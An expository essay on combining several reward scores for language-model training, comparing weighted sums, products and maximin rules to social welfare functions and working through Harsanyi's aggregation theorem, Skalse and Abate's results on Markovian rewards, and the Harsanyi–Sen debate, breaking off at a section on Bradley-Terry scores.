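# Weighted sums of rewards as social welfare functions over principles

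## Reward blending and social welfare functions

Reward blending combines several scores for an AI system's output into one number, which training then tries to increase. Developers want a language model's answers to be helpful, harmless and honest, among other things, but common training algorithms take a single number per answer. Developers usually get that number from a weighted sum, in which they score the answer on each principle, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Long before language models existed, welfare economists knew this formula as a way to rank outcomes for a society whose members want different things. They call such a ranking rule a social welfare function, and they have debated when a weighted sum is the right one and what its weights mean. It isn't obvious how closely principles resemble people, and the economists' arguments apply to AI training only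 to the extent that they do.

### From several principles to one reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define a policy as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model in training is one such policy. A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the reward model so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the starting model.

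Several principles mean several scores. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write down the general case. There are d reward functions r₁ to r_d, and weights w₁ to w_d that are never negative and add up to one. The policy maximises the average, over prompts and over its own responses, of

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

minus the penalty for drift. Any rule that turns several scores into one number to maximise is a scalarization, and this one is linear scalarization. Suppose helpfulness has weight 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25. A response that scores 8 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness earns 7, and so does a response that scores 6 and 10. The weights work as an exchange rate: one point of helpfulness buys three points of harmlessness, at every level of either score.

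Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, call weighted averaging of rewards common practice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls a normalized weighted sum the standard choice for rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of all positive weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set such weights by hand in medicine and science: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With these weights, an answer that misses an essential point can make up the full loss by meeting one additional important criterion and one additional optional one, an effect that *Scoring Higher,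 Answering Worse* calls compensation.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) came closest to building a blended reward from a full set of principles. They split the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items and used the 89 that mattered for their experiments. This was an academic study on other developers' models, so it is not evidence about how Anthropic trains Claude. They estimated starting weights from AI rankings of candidate responses, then changed some weights by hand. For each prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest weighted sum and fine-tuned the model on the picks, a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, as expected if the weights work as intended.

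A reward's weight doesn't always determine how much it influences a model. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. The paper's remedy was to give the easy reward only once the hard one had passed a threshold, which is no longer a weighted sum. Gaebler and colleagues' results may differ partly because choosing from a fixed pool of candidates leaves a model less room to maximise the easy objective than reinforcement learning does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even equal weights need not give equal influence, because a judge model separates good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others.

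Some training avoids the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method they call implicit aggregation, in which a judge model reads the response and the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. This did better overall than their explicit weighted sum, though they grant that the sum is easier to interpret. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, describes a similar method for a constitution, in which one judge model reads the entire Swiss AI Charter and gives a response a single score from 1 to 9. Such a judge must still trade principles off against each other, but the trade-off is hard to determine because there are no separate scores for honesty or harmlessness and no weights to inspect or dispute. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a majority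 vote over the same fixed set of principles. The two agreed on the better of two responses only 73% of the time, where coin flips would give about 50%.

OpenAI multiplied two scores instead of adding them to reward GPT-5's responses to safety-related prompts during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward as a helpfulness score times a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer therefore gets 0. An equal-weight average would have given it 0.5, the same as an answer that scored 0.5 on both. The paper reports gains in safety and helpfulness over older training that rewarded correct refusals, but we can't tell from this comparison whether a product works better than a sum.

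The experiments with weighted sums above used fairly small models, of roughly 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and "default" in these papers refers to research practice. OpenAI's reward, which has the clearest link to a widely used product, multiplies its components rather than adding them.

### The same formula in welfare economics

A social welfare function ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people affected. It takes one utility per person and returns a single number for the outcome. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up, and a weighted utilitarian version first multiplies each person's utility by a welfare weight. A blended reward has the same form, with principles in place of people, scores in place of utilities, and reward weights in place of welfare weights. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) explicitly treats the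 scalarization as a welfare function and the learning agent as a welfare maximiser.

Comparing a weighted sum of rewards to a social welfare function is useful only if the economists' reasons for using the sum also apply to rewards, since weighted sums also appear in unrelated places such as school grades and stock indices. The most important of these reasons is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives the weighted sum from conditions on how individuals and society rank gambles. Other social welfare functions have their own justifications and give different results from the sum even in ordinary cases.

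A user asks which common medicines are dangerous in combination. Response A gives a full list with amounts, which is useful to a worried parent but also to someone who means harm. Response B names the main combinations without the amounts. Response C offers general cautions and the number of a poison helpline. Suppose the reward models score the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, as A = (9, 1), B = (5.5, 3) and C = (4, 4), where higher is better. Suppose also that a point means the same on both scales, which is a large assumption.

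| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 | **16.5** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

A has the highest sum, B has the highest product (which economists call Nash welfare), and C has the highest minimum (the rule known as maximin). All three rules use the same scores and treat the two principles alike. A developer who agrees with every score still has to choose a rule, and that choice determines which answer the user sees. The weights can also change the result. If harmlessness gets three quarters of the weight, the sums become 3, 3.625 and 4, so C wins.

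Welfare economics offers several uncontroversial requirements that might narrow the choice of social welfare function. Under the Pareto principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as good for every component and better for at least one. (Fan, Peng and colleagues call this monotonicity.) Anonymity requires that swapping the components' labels leave the ranking unchanged, so (9, 1) and (1, 9) count as equally good. Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, moving an amount from a better-off component to a worse-off one improves the outcome, provided the amount is less than the gap between them.

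None of these requirements decides between A, B and C. A is the most helpful, C is the most harmless and B lies between them on both, so the Pareto requirement does not rank them. Anonymity does not apply because no response has another's scores in reverse order, and Pigou-Dalton does not apply because the totals differ, so no response results from another by a transfer. The requirements do distinguish between the rules, however. Moving one point in response A from helpfulness to harmlessness gives (8, 2). This leaves the equal-weight sum at 10 but raises the product from 9 to 16 and the minimum from 1 to 2. The sum therefore fails the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which such a transfer is an improvement. A sum with unequal weights also violates anonymity. With three quarters of the weight on harmlessness, (9, 1) earns 3 and (1, 9) earns 7. A developer who thinks harmlessness matters more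 would want this unequal treatment, but it would be harder to justify if the two components were two citizens.

There is some evidence that the rule also matters in actual training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. One version added the two scores. The other first transformed the harmlessness score, doubling values below zero and flattening those above it with a logarithm. This penalized very harmful answers more and rewarded extra safety less in answers that were already safe. With a larger model as judge, the second version won 75% of the comparisons that were not ties on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. However, the baseline sum weighted the two scores equally. A sum with more weight on harmlessness might have closed part of the gap, so the result is stronger evidence against the equal-weight sum than against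 weighted sums in general.

### Principles or people

The components of a blended reward can represent principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or people and groups of people. Each score measures how well a response meets a standard in the first case, and how well it suits a person or group in the second. Fan, Peng and colleagues mention both possibilities but treat the components as users to whom the system should be fair. They object that the equal-weight sum prefers 10 for one user and 0 for another to 4 for each. This objection has force when the 0 belongs to a person. If the 0 is a score for conciseness, the objection needs another argument, perhaps that a long-winded answer burdens its readers.

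Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training from human feedback treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where annotators really disagree about what a good answer is, fitting one reward model to all of them aggregates their preferences, even if the developer didn't intend this and the reward formula has no terms for individual people. Halpern and colleagues also regard a constitution as a product of aggregation over normative principles, with discretion still needed when the principles conflict.

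The two readings can also be nested. Kim and colleagues let each user have a personal set of weights, which makes one person's utility a blend of principle scores. If one user gives helpfulness three times the weight of harmlessness and another does the reverse, the first user's utilities for responses A, B and C above are 7, 4.875 and 4, and the second user's are 3, 3.625 and 4. The products of the two users' utilities are 21, about 17.7 and 16, so A wins. Multiplying the two principle scores, as in the table, makes B win instead. The results differ because the first product balances two users, each of whom already trades harmlessness against helpfulness at their own rate, while the second balances the two principles directly.

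## Harsanyi's theorem and its premises

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives the weighted sum from premises about lotteries, without assuming addition. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. For example, a policy that answers a prompt with response A 30% of the time and response C 70% of the time is a lottery over responses.

### The statement

The theorem builds on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about one agent's preferences between lotteries. One version of their axioms has four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers p to q and q to r, it also prefers p to r. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two it prefers. Finally, if it prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other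 mixture is worse. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and preferred the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are its von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature: if u works, so does 2u + 3.

Now take n components, which may be people or principles, with VNM utilities U₁ to Uₙ, and an aggregate with utility W. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used three premises:

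1. Each component has VNM preferences over the lotteries.
2. The aggregate has VNM preferences over the same lotteries.
3. Pareto indifference holds: if every component ranks two lotteries as equal, so does the aggregate.

It follows that there are weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice.

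Pareto indifference means that the aggregate depends only on the individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, quote Harsanyi's rejection of "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". For a blended reward, the premise means that the reward may depend only on the expected scores. The theorem also fails unless all parties use the same probabilities. The examples below further assume, without argument, that a reward model's score is a VNM utility.

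### The proof

Two of the responses to the question about medicines, A and C, score (9, 1) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has expected scores of (6.5, 2.5). If another response, D, scores exactly (6.5, 2.5), then D and the policy are equal on both principles, so by Pareto indifference they are equal for the aggregate. The aggregate also follows expected utility, so the policy's value is the average of W(A) and W(C), and W(D) must equal that average. The equal-weight sum meets this condition, with 10 for A, 8 for C and 9 for D. The product does not, because the average of 9 for A and 16 for C is 12.5, while D's product is 16.25.

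The general proof applies the same idea to all lotteries at once.

1. Describe each lottery p by its list of expected utilities, (U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)). By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same W. So W depends only on the list, and we can write W(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)) for some function F.
2. Now mix two lotteries, taking p with probability t and q otherwise. Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If p has the list x and q has the list y, the mixture has the list tx + (1 − t)y.
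3. The aggregate's utility is linear in probabilities too, so the mixture is worth tW(p) + (1 − t)W(q). Putting this together with step 2 gives F(tx + (1 − t)y) = tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y).
4. F therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between achievable lists, and a function like that is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Step 4 is easiest to see with two components, where F(x₁, x₂) is a height above a flat map. Three achievable lists that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and exactly one flat surface passes through the heights at its corners. This surface has the formula a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b. Any list inside the triangle is a mixture of the corners, so by step 3 its height lies on the surface. An achievable list outside the triangle can be joined by a line to a point strictly inside it. The height changes at a constant rate along this line, and the stretch inside the triangle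 determines the rate, so the outside list's height also lies on the surface. The same argument works for more components, with more corners.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a different proof that makes the premises' consequences easier to see. In their example, two lotteries divide fruit between Ann and Bob. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both get fruit they like or neither does. In the second, it decides which one does. Each person has the same chance of getting fruit they like in both lotteries, so the aggregate must rank the lotteries equally. Applied to principles, this is a strong requirement. Compare a policy whose answers score (10, 10) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise with one whose answers score (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) otherwise. Under the second policy, every answer is either useless or dangerous. Both policies have expected scores of (5, 5), so Pareto indifference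 requires the aggregate to rank them equally.

Their proof also gives the weights a concrete meaning. If the aggregate's utility is 1 for the outcome where Ann and Bob each get their favourite and 0 for the outcome where each gets their least favourite, Ann's weight is the aggregate's utility for the outcome where she gets her favourite and Bob gets his least favourite.

This proof, like Harsanyi's original, assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi stated this assumption only in 1992. The assumption is doubtful for principles, since there may be no response that is as helpful as A and also completely harmless. The four-step proof above doesn't need it, although without it more than one set of weights may fit the same preferences.

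### Signs and sizes of the weights

Pareto indifference applies only when every component ranks two options equally, so it doesn't settle whether the components' weights are positive or negative. For example, a reward equal to helpfulness minus harmlessness satisfies all three premises. To rule it out, we need a condition that also covers cases where the components favour one option.

| Condition | What it requires | Weights |
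|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Equal for every component implies equal for the aggregate | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | At least as good for every component implies at least as good for the aggregate | Zero or positive |
| Ex ante Pareto | Better for every component implies better for the aggregate | Zero or positive, with at least one positive |
| Pareto indifference plus strict Pareto | At least as good for every component and better for one implies better for the aggregate | All positive |

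*Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gives the results for Pareto indifference and semistrong Pareto, and *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, gives the result for strict Pareto. In each case, weights with these signs exist, but weights with other signs may produce the same ranking. For example, if two scores are always identical, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 3 and −1.

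The result for ex ante Pareto requires that some lottery c be better than another lottery d for every component. Given such a pair, ex ante Pareto implies Pareto indifference, so we don't have to assume it separately. Suppose p and q are equally good for every component. If we mix a small chance of c into p and the same chance of d into q, the first mixture is better for every component, so it is better for the aggregate, however small the chance. If q were better than p for the aggregate, a small enough chance would not reverse that ranking. So q is not better than p for the aggregate, and the same argument with p and q swapped shows that p is not better than q.

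A reward can have a negative weight without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent's VNM utility for each response is the product of the response's scores, which is 9 for A, 16.5 for B and 16 for C. If these are the only three responses, no two different lotteries have the same expected scores, so Pareto indifference holds automatically and the theorem applies. The weights that reproduce the agent's utilities are −17 for helpfulness and −26 for harmlessness, with a constant of 188. Both weights are negative even though the product rises with each score. This happens because B lies slightly below the straight line between A and C, so some mixtures of A and C have higher expected scores than B on both rewards. Those mixtures have a lower expected product than B because A's product is so low.

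Even strict Pareto leaves the sizes of the weights open. If the two weights are positive and add up to one, A has the highest weighted sum when the weight on harmlessness is below 0.625, C has the highest when it is above 0.625, and B never does. The theorem therefore gives a developer a reason to reject B but doesn't help in choosing between A and C, which is probably the more important choice.

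The theorem also doesn't imply equal weights. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955 and also saw that different observers might arrive at different weightings. He later suggested choosing the individuals' utility scales so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible, since doubling a utility and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the individuals count equally. Mongin and Pivato object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this rescaling. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) add assumptions that bring the theorem closer to classical utilitarianism, but they too admit they haven't shown that the weights are equal. Equal weights need a further premise, such as anonymity, which only makes sense if we can compare levels across components.

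The economist Amartya Sen had a related complaint, that the original theorem finds weights for one fixed set of individual preferences, so different preferences could come with different weights. Mongin (1994) recounts that Sen wanted an argument in which the weights stay the same when the individuals' utilities change. Mongin supplied a version of the theorem that covers many sets of utilities at once.

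### An argument about AI design

Some writers on AI safety have used the theorem to argue that a safe AI has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. They are discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should act on the combined preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. The argument assumes that each person and the AI satisfy the VNM axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. By the results above, the AI then maximises a weighted sum. A VNM agent that maximises anything else would, in some possible choice, pick an option that everyone considers worse.

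For example, this happens when the product-maximising agent chooses between response B and a policy that gives A 32% of the time and C 68% of the time. The policy's expected scores of (5.6, 3.04) beat B's (5.5, 3) on both principles. But its expected product is 13.76, against 16.5 for B, so the agent picks B.

The argument is aimed mainly at people who would add a term for equality to the AI's goals. Its proponents hold that equality is valuable only because people are averse to risk, and that VNM utilities already account for that aversion. An AI that also cared about equality between utilities would sometimes choose something that everyone would vote against.

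One reply is that the theorem shows only that such a choice is possible, not how often it comes up or how large the loss is. In the example, B is worse by 0.1 points of helpfulness and 0.04 points of harmlessness, and a developer might gladly accept that loss to avoid publishing the full list of amounts in a third of conversations. But the choice is an ordinary one for a language model, whose policy already picks responses at random, so mixtures of A and C are always available. A developer who still prefers B denies that only expected scores matter, and so rejects ex ante Pareto.

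Other critics reject the VNM premises. Human preferences often violate the axioms, and an aggregate preference that accounts for fairness might rank a fair lottery above each of its outcomes, which the axioms rule out. An agent that multiplied the expected scores would choose the mixed policy over B, since 5.6 times 3.04 is about 17. That choice agrees with ex ante Pareto in this case, but the agent would violate the second premise.

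Another objection is that people might reasonably demand that the AI leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Suppose two factions want the same indivisible territory, and each would have a 30% chance of winning it in a war. An AI that maximises a weighted sum gives the territory to whichever faction's victory counts for more, and the other faction's chances fall from 30% to zero. If the two victories count equally, every division of the chances has the same weighted sum, so maximising the sum gives the AI no reason to preserve either side's 30% chance. I find this objection strong where the AI needs the factions' consent, but weaker as a claim about what is best. For example, an AI that frees a captive leaves the kidnapper worse off, but hardly anyone would let the kidnapper block the rescue.

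The argument also assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences. An AI that can create people or change what they want could raise the sum by doing so, and the theorem doesn't determine whose utilities the sum should include.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem is more compatible with equality than the argument suggests. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other has none. The theorem makes the aggregate's treatment of inequality depend on individuals' attitudes to risk. Proponents of the argument can accept this, since they oppose only an extra concern for equality on top of the utilities. But they need a reason to think that the right attitude to inequality is exactly the one that people's attitudes to risk imply.

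### The theorem in reinforcement learning

Harsanyi considered a single choice between lotteries. In reinforcement learning, a system usually acts many times. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which multi-objective tasks a developer can express as one Markovian reward.

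They start with k reward functions, R₁ to R_k, and write J₁ to J_k for a policy's value under each. They define a multi-objective task as any rule that ranks all policies based on these k values. A single reward expresses the task if it puts all policies in the same order. They prove that if any Markovian reward expresses the task, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does. So if no weighted sum of the rewards gives the right ranking, no other Markovian reward will either.

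The setup closely parallels Harsanyi's, with the possible histories of states and actions as the outcomes and the single reward as the aggregate. A rule that uses only J₁ to J_k satisfies Pareto indifference by definition. As in the basic version of Harsanyi's theorem, the weights can have any sign.

The theorem still differs from Harsanyi's in more than notation. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes, whereas there may be infinitely many histories. His Pareto premise also covers every probability distribution over outcomes, whereas a policy can produce only some distributions over histories because the environment limits what actions can do. Harsanyi's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes and the set of distributions is restricted.

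Their proof gets around this by describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Under any Markovian reward, a policy's value is a weighted sum of these frequencies, which restores the linearity that Harsanyi got from expected utility. The frequencies are constrained, but around some policies they can shift slightly in every relevant direction. Any shift that leaves J₁ to J_k unchanged can therefore be scaled down until a policy can carry it out. The scaled-down shift doesn't change the task's ranking, so it doesn't change the value under the single reward. By linearity, neither does the original shift. The value under the single reward is therefore a linear function of J₁ to J_k.

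Several objectives that developers might well want can't be expressed in this way, except in special cases. One is maximin, which ranks policies by the lowest of their values. Suppose that one response scores (9, 1) and another scores (1, 9). Always giving the same response leaves the lower value at 1, but giving each half the time raises it to 5. Under a single reward, the mixed policy's value is the average of the other two, so it can't rank above both. The exception is when the same reward is the lowest under every policy. This is true of A, B and C, where harmlessness never exceeds helpfulness, so maximin over those three is the same as maximising harmlessness alone.

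A lexicographic objective ranks policies by one reward and uses the next only to break ties, as in "be harmless first, then helpful". A weighted sum cannot reproduce this ranking, however large the weight on harmlessness, because some pairs of policies differ so little in harmlessness and so much in helpfulness that the sum puts them in the wrong order. This holds whenever at least two of the rewards vary between policies and rank them neither identically nor in exact reverse.

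Skalse and Abate also cover two kinds of threshold objective. One counts how many rewards reach a set minimum, and the other maximises one reward subject to a minimum on another, as in "be as helpful as possible above a safety floor". A single reward generally can't express either objective, because both treat policies just above and just below the minimum very differently, while a policy's value under a single reward changes gradually as its behaviour does. The exceptions are minimums that every policy meets or that no policy can meet and, for the second objective, pairs of rewards that rank all policies the same way.

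These results depend on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If it only has to make one desired policy optimal, then some Markovian reward works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, such as a reward of 0 for the desired actions and −1 for all others. But a developer who could write that reward would already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That seems right, although a reward that ranked only those policies correctly would be enough in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a reward.

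A single reward can still be a nonlinear function of several scores. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, for example, multiplied each response's helpfulness score by its safety score. This reward ranks policies by their average product, which the separate averages of helpfulness and safety don't determine. Response D and the half-and-half policy of A and C have the same average scores but average products of 16.25 and 12.5. A product reward is therefore not a multi-objective task in Skalse and Abate's sense, and their theorem doesn't exclude it. The theorem does exclude using one Markovian reward to maximise, for instance, the lower of a policy's average helpfulness and average harmlessness. Developers can still train for such goals with methods that track each average separately, and Skalse and Abate outline one for any smooth function of the averages.

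### When the premises hold only approximately

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations of the Pareto condition don't overturn the theorem's conclusion. Otherwise the theorem would have little bearing on practice, because reward models are noisy and no real system satisfies a Pareto condition exactly.

Nascimento keeps the VNM premises but relaxes semistrong Pareto, so that if p is at least as good as q for every component, W(p) may fall below W(q) by at most ε. This relaxed condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of W for every lottery. The same is true of a similarly relaxed Pareto indifference if the weights can have any sign. The bound is ε/2 because the gap between W and the best weighted sum varies by at most ε, and the constant can be chosen to centre that gap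 on zero. To keep every weight strictly positive, Nascimento needs a stronger condition than the relaxed version of strict Pareto.

How useful this is depends on the size of ε relative to the range of W. If ε is as large as the range, the relaxed condition permits any W. In one of Nascimento's examples, two people have exactly opposite preferences about the first of three outcomes, and neither cares about the difference between the other two. A decision maker who values the outcomes at 0, 0.9 and 1 is within 0.05 of a weighted sum. One who values them at 0, 0 and 1 cares a great deal about the difference between the last two, which matters to neither person, and no weighted sum approximates those values better than a constant does.

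For well-behaved cases, including any finite set of responses, Nascimento shows that the distance to the nearest weighted sum with no negative weights is exactly half of the largest violation. The product-maximising agent's largest violation is preferring B to a policy that gives A a third of the time and C the rest of the time. That policy matches B on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness, but its expected product is 2.83 lower. The nearest weighted sum therefore differs from the product by at most 1.42, and the three products range from 9 to 16.5. This sum gives helpfulness no weight and values A at 10.4, B at 15.1 and C at 17.4. Its best response is C, whereas the agent's is B, so a small error in utility can change which answer the user sees when the leading options are close.

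## Reward scores and the utilities the theorem assumes

Harsanyi's theorem yields a weighted sum of VNM utilities, and the examples so far have assumed that reward scores are VNM utilities. A developer who cites the theorem to support a blended reward needs that assumption to be true. Even if it is, the sum might add up the wrong thing, because VNM utilities summarise choices between lotteries and may not measure how good an outcome is. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether they do.

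### The Sen-Weymark objection

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The theorem is about VNM utilities, and it does not show that these increase in proportion to well-being. If one outcome is better for Ann than another, her utility and her well-being are both higher in it, but one may be much higher and the other only slightly.

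Suppose the pairs of numbers for responses A, B and C are two people's VNM utilities. With equal weights, A again has the highest sum. Now suppose each person's well-being is the square root of their utility. The well-being levels are then (3, 1), (2.35, 1.73) and (2, 2), with totals of 4, 4.08 and 4, so a utilitarian would choose B. An observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises with equal weights still chooses A. This observer adds up the squares of well-being levels, which favours people who are already well off. If utility is instead the square root of well-being, as in the earlier example, the observer favours the badly off. The theorem holds in both cases, although neither observer is a utilitarian.

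John Weymark formalised the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). He also stressed that the VNM axioms concern only the order in which an agent ranks lotteries. Ranking lotteries by the cube of their expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, so the axioms don't require anyone to use expected utility rather than its cube. If we replace everyone's expected utility with its cube, the observer's formula is no longer a weighted sum, although nobody's preferences have changed.

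### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Harsanyi thought the dispute was only about words. He accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which Sen maximised a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but refused to call them welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves says this does not answer Sen, though she defends Harsanyi on other grounds.

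Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, partly defends Harsanyi's use of VNM utilities. A person's VNM utilities record their attitude to risk, and an observer who rescales them nonlinearly loses that information. Harsanyi wanted to connect people's attitudes to risk with society's attitude to inequality, so he had a reason to keep the VNM numbers. But Mongin grants that this doesn't show that the numbers measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Luce and Raiffa had warned in 1957 that inferring this from the axioms was a fallacy, and the experimental evidence is mostly unfavourable. Mongin concludes that only a normative argument could justify treating the numbers as measures of preference strength.

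John Broome and Mathias Risse looked within expected utility theory for a justification for treating the VNM scale as the measure of welfare. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that they had found a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not think it gave a compelling moral reason to use the scale this way. Another of Broome's proposals relies on facts about strength of preference, which the VNM axioms don't supply.

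*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) addresses Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of welfare. It starts with a utilitarian observer who already has a well-being number for each person and ranks risk-free outcomes by the sum. Each person's numbers need only put outcomes in the same order as that person's own preferences. The main assumption, called H, is that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

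Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the extended ranking, so the observer also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of VNM utilities. This sum must give the same ranking as the sum of well-being. If Ann loses one unit of well-being and Bob gains one, the total is unchanged, so the observer is indifferent, and Ann's loss of weighted utility must equal Bob's gain. Bob's gain in going from 3 to 4 is the same whether Ann drops from 9 to 8 or from 6 to 5, so both drops must reduce Ann's utility by the same amount. Repeating this at other levels and with smaller units shows that her utility changes at a constant rate with her well-being. The full proof also requires continuity and enough independent variation in people's well-being. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights may be unequal.

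The argument depends mainly on assumption H. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their well-being. Each prefers 4 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and 0, since the expected utilities are 2 and about 1.6. If one toss settles the outcome for both, an observer who maximises expected total well-being chooses the toss, because its expected total is 10 rather than 8, and so overrides a preference that Ann and Bob share. An observer who respects such preferences has to add up the square roots instead, and then no longer ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. So H is false in this case. Given the paper's other assumptions, H holds only if utility is already a linear function of well-being, which is what Sen doubted.

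Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that none of their assumptions implies this match by itself. Their argument works against a utilitarian who accepts both the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition for lotteries, but not against one who thinks that people are cautious about their own well-being and that an impartial observer shouldn't be. They acknowledge serious objections to both conditions, but regard them as separate from the claim that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

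Greaves doubts that well-being ever had an independent scale for VNM utilities to match, though Harsanyi's critics asked him to prove such a match. Workers moving cubic packages might ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People agreed on which lives were better and could say roughly when one gain was larger than another, but no exact scale was fixed. On this view, Harsanyi could stipulate that the word refers to a VNM scale, much as a physics textbook stipulates which of two relativistic quantities "mass" refers to.

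Greaves's case depends partly on how poor the alternatives are. One is to assume that well-being is happiness and count the distinguishable steps between two levels of it. Another is to use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness in the brain, perhaps the firing rate of certain neurons. A third is to add up separate values for dimensions of a life, such as health and housing, but this only works if the value of one doesn't depend on the others. Greaves objects that the first two measures might not reflect how much a change matters. The VNM scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She presents her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" as tentative.

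This is probably Harsanyi's best reply, but it helps a developer less. Harsanyi could adopt the VNM scale because he assumed that people already had preferences between lotteries from which to construct it. A developer who adds up reward scores has already adopted another scale, the one the reward model was trained on. Some principles also have independent measures of the kind that Greaves thinks well-being lacks. For example, a developer could measure harmlessness by the expected number of injuries, and there would then be a fact about whether a VNM utility for harmlessness rises in step with that number.

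### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns win rates into scores. If annotators prefer response y to response z with probability P, the model sets

score(y) − score(z) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

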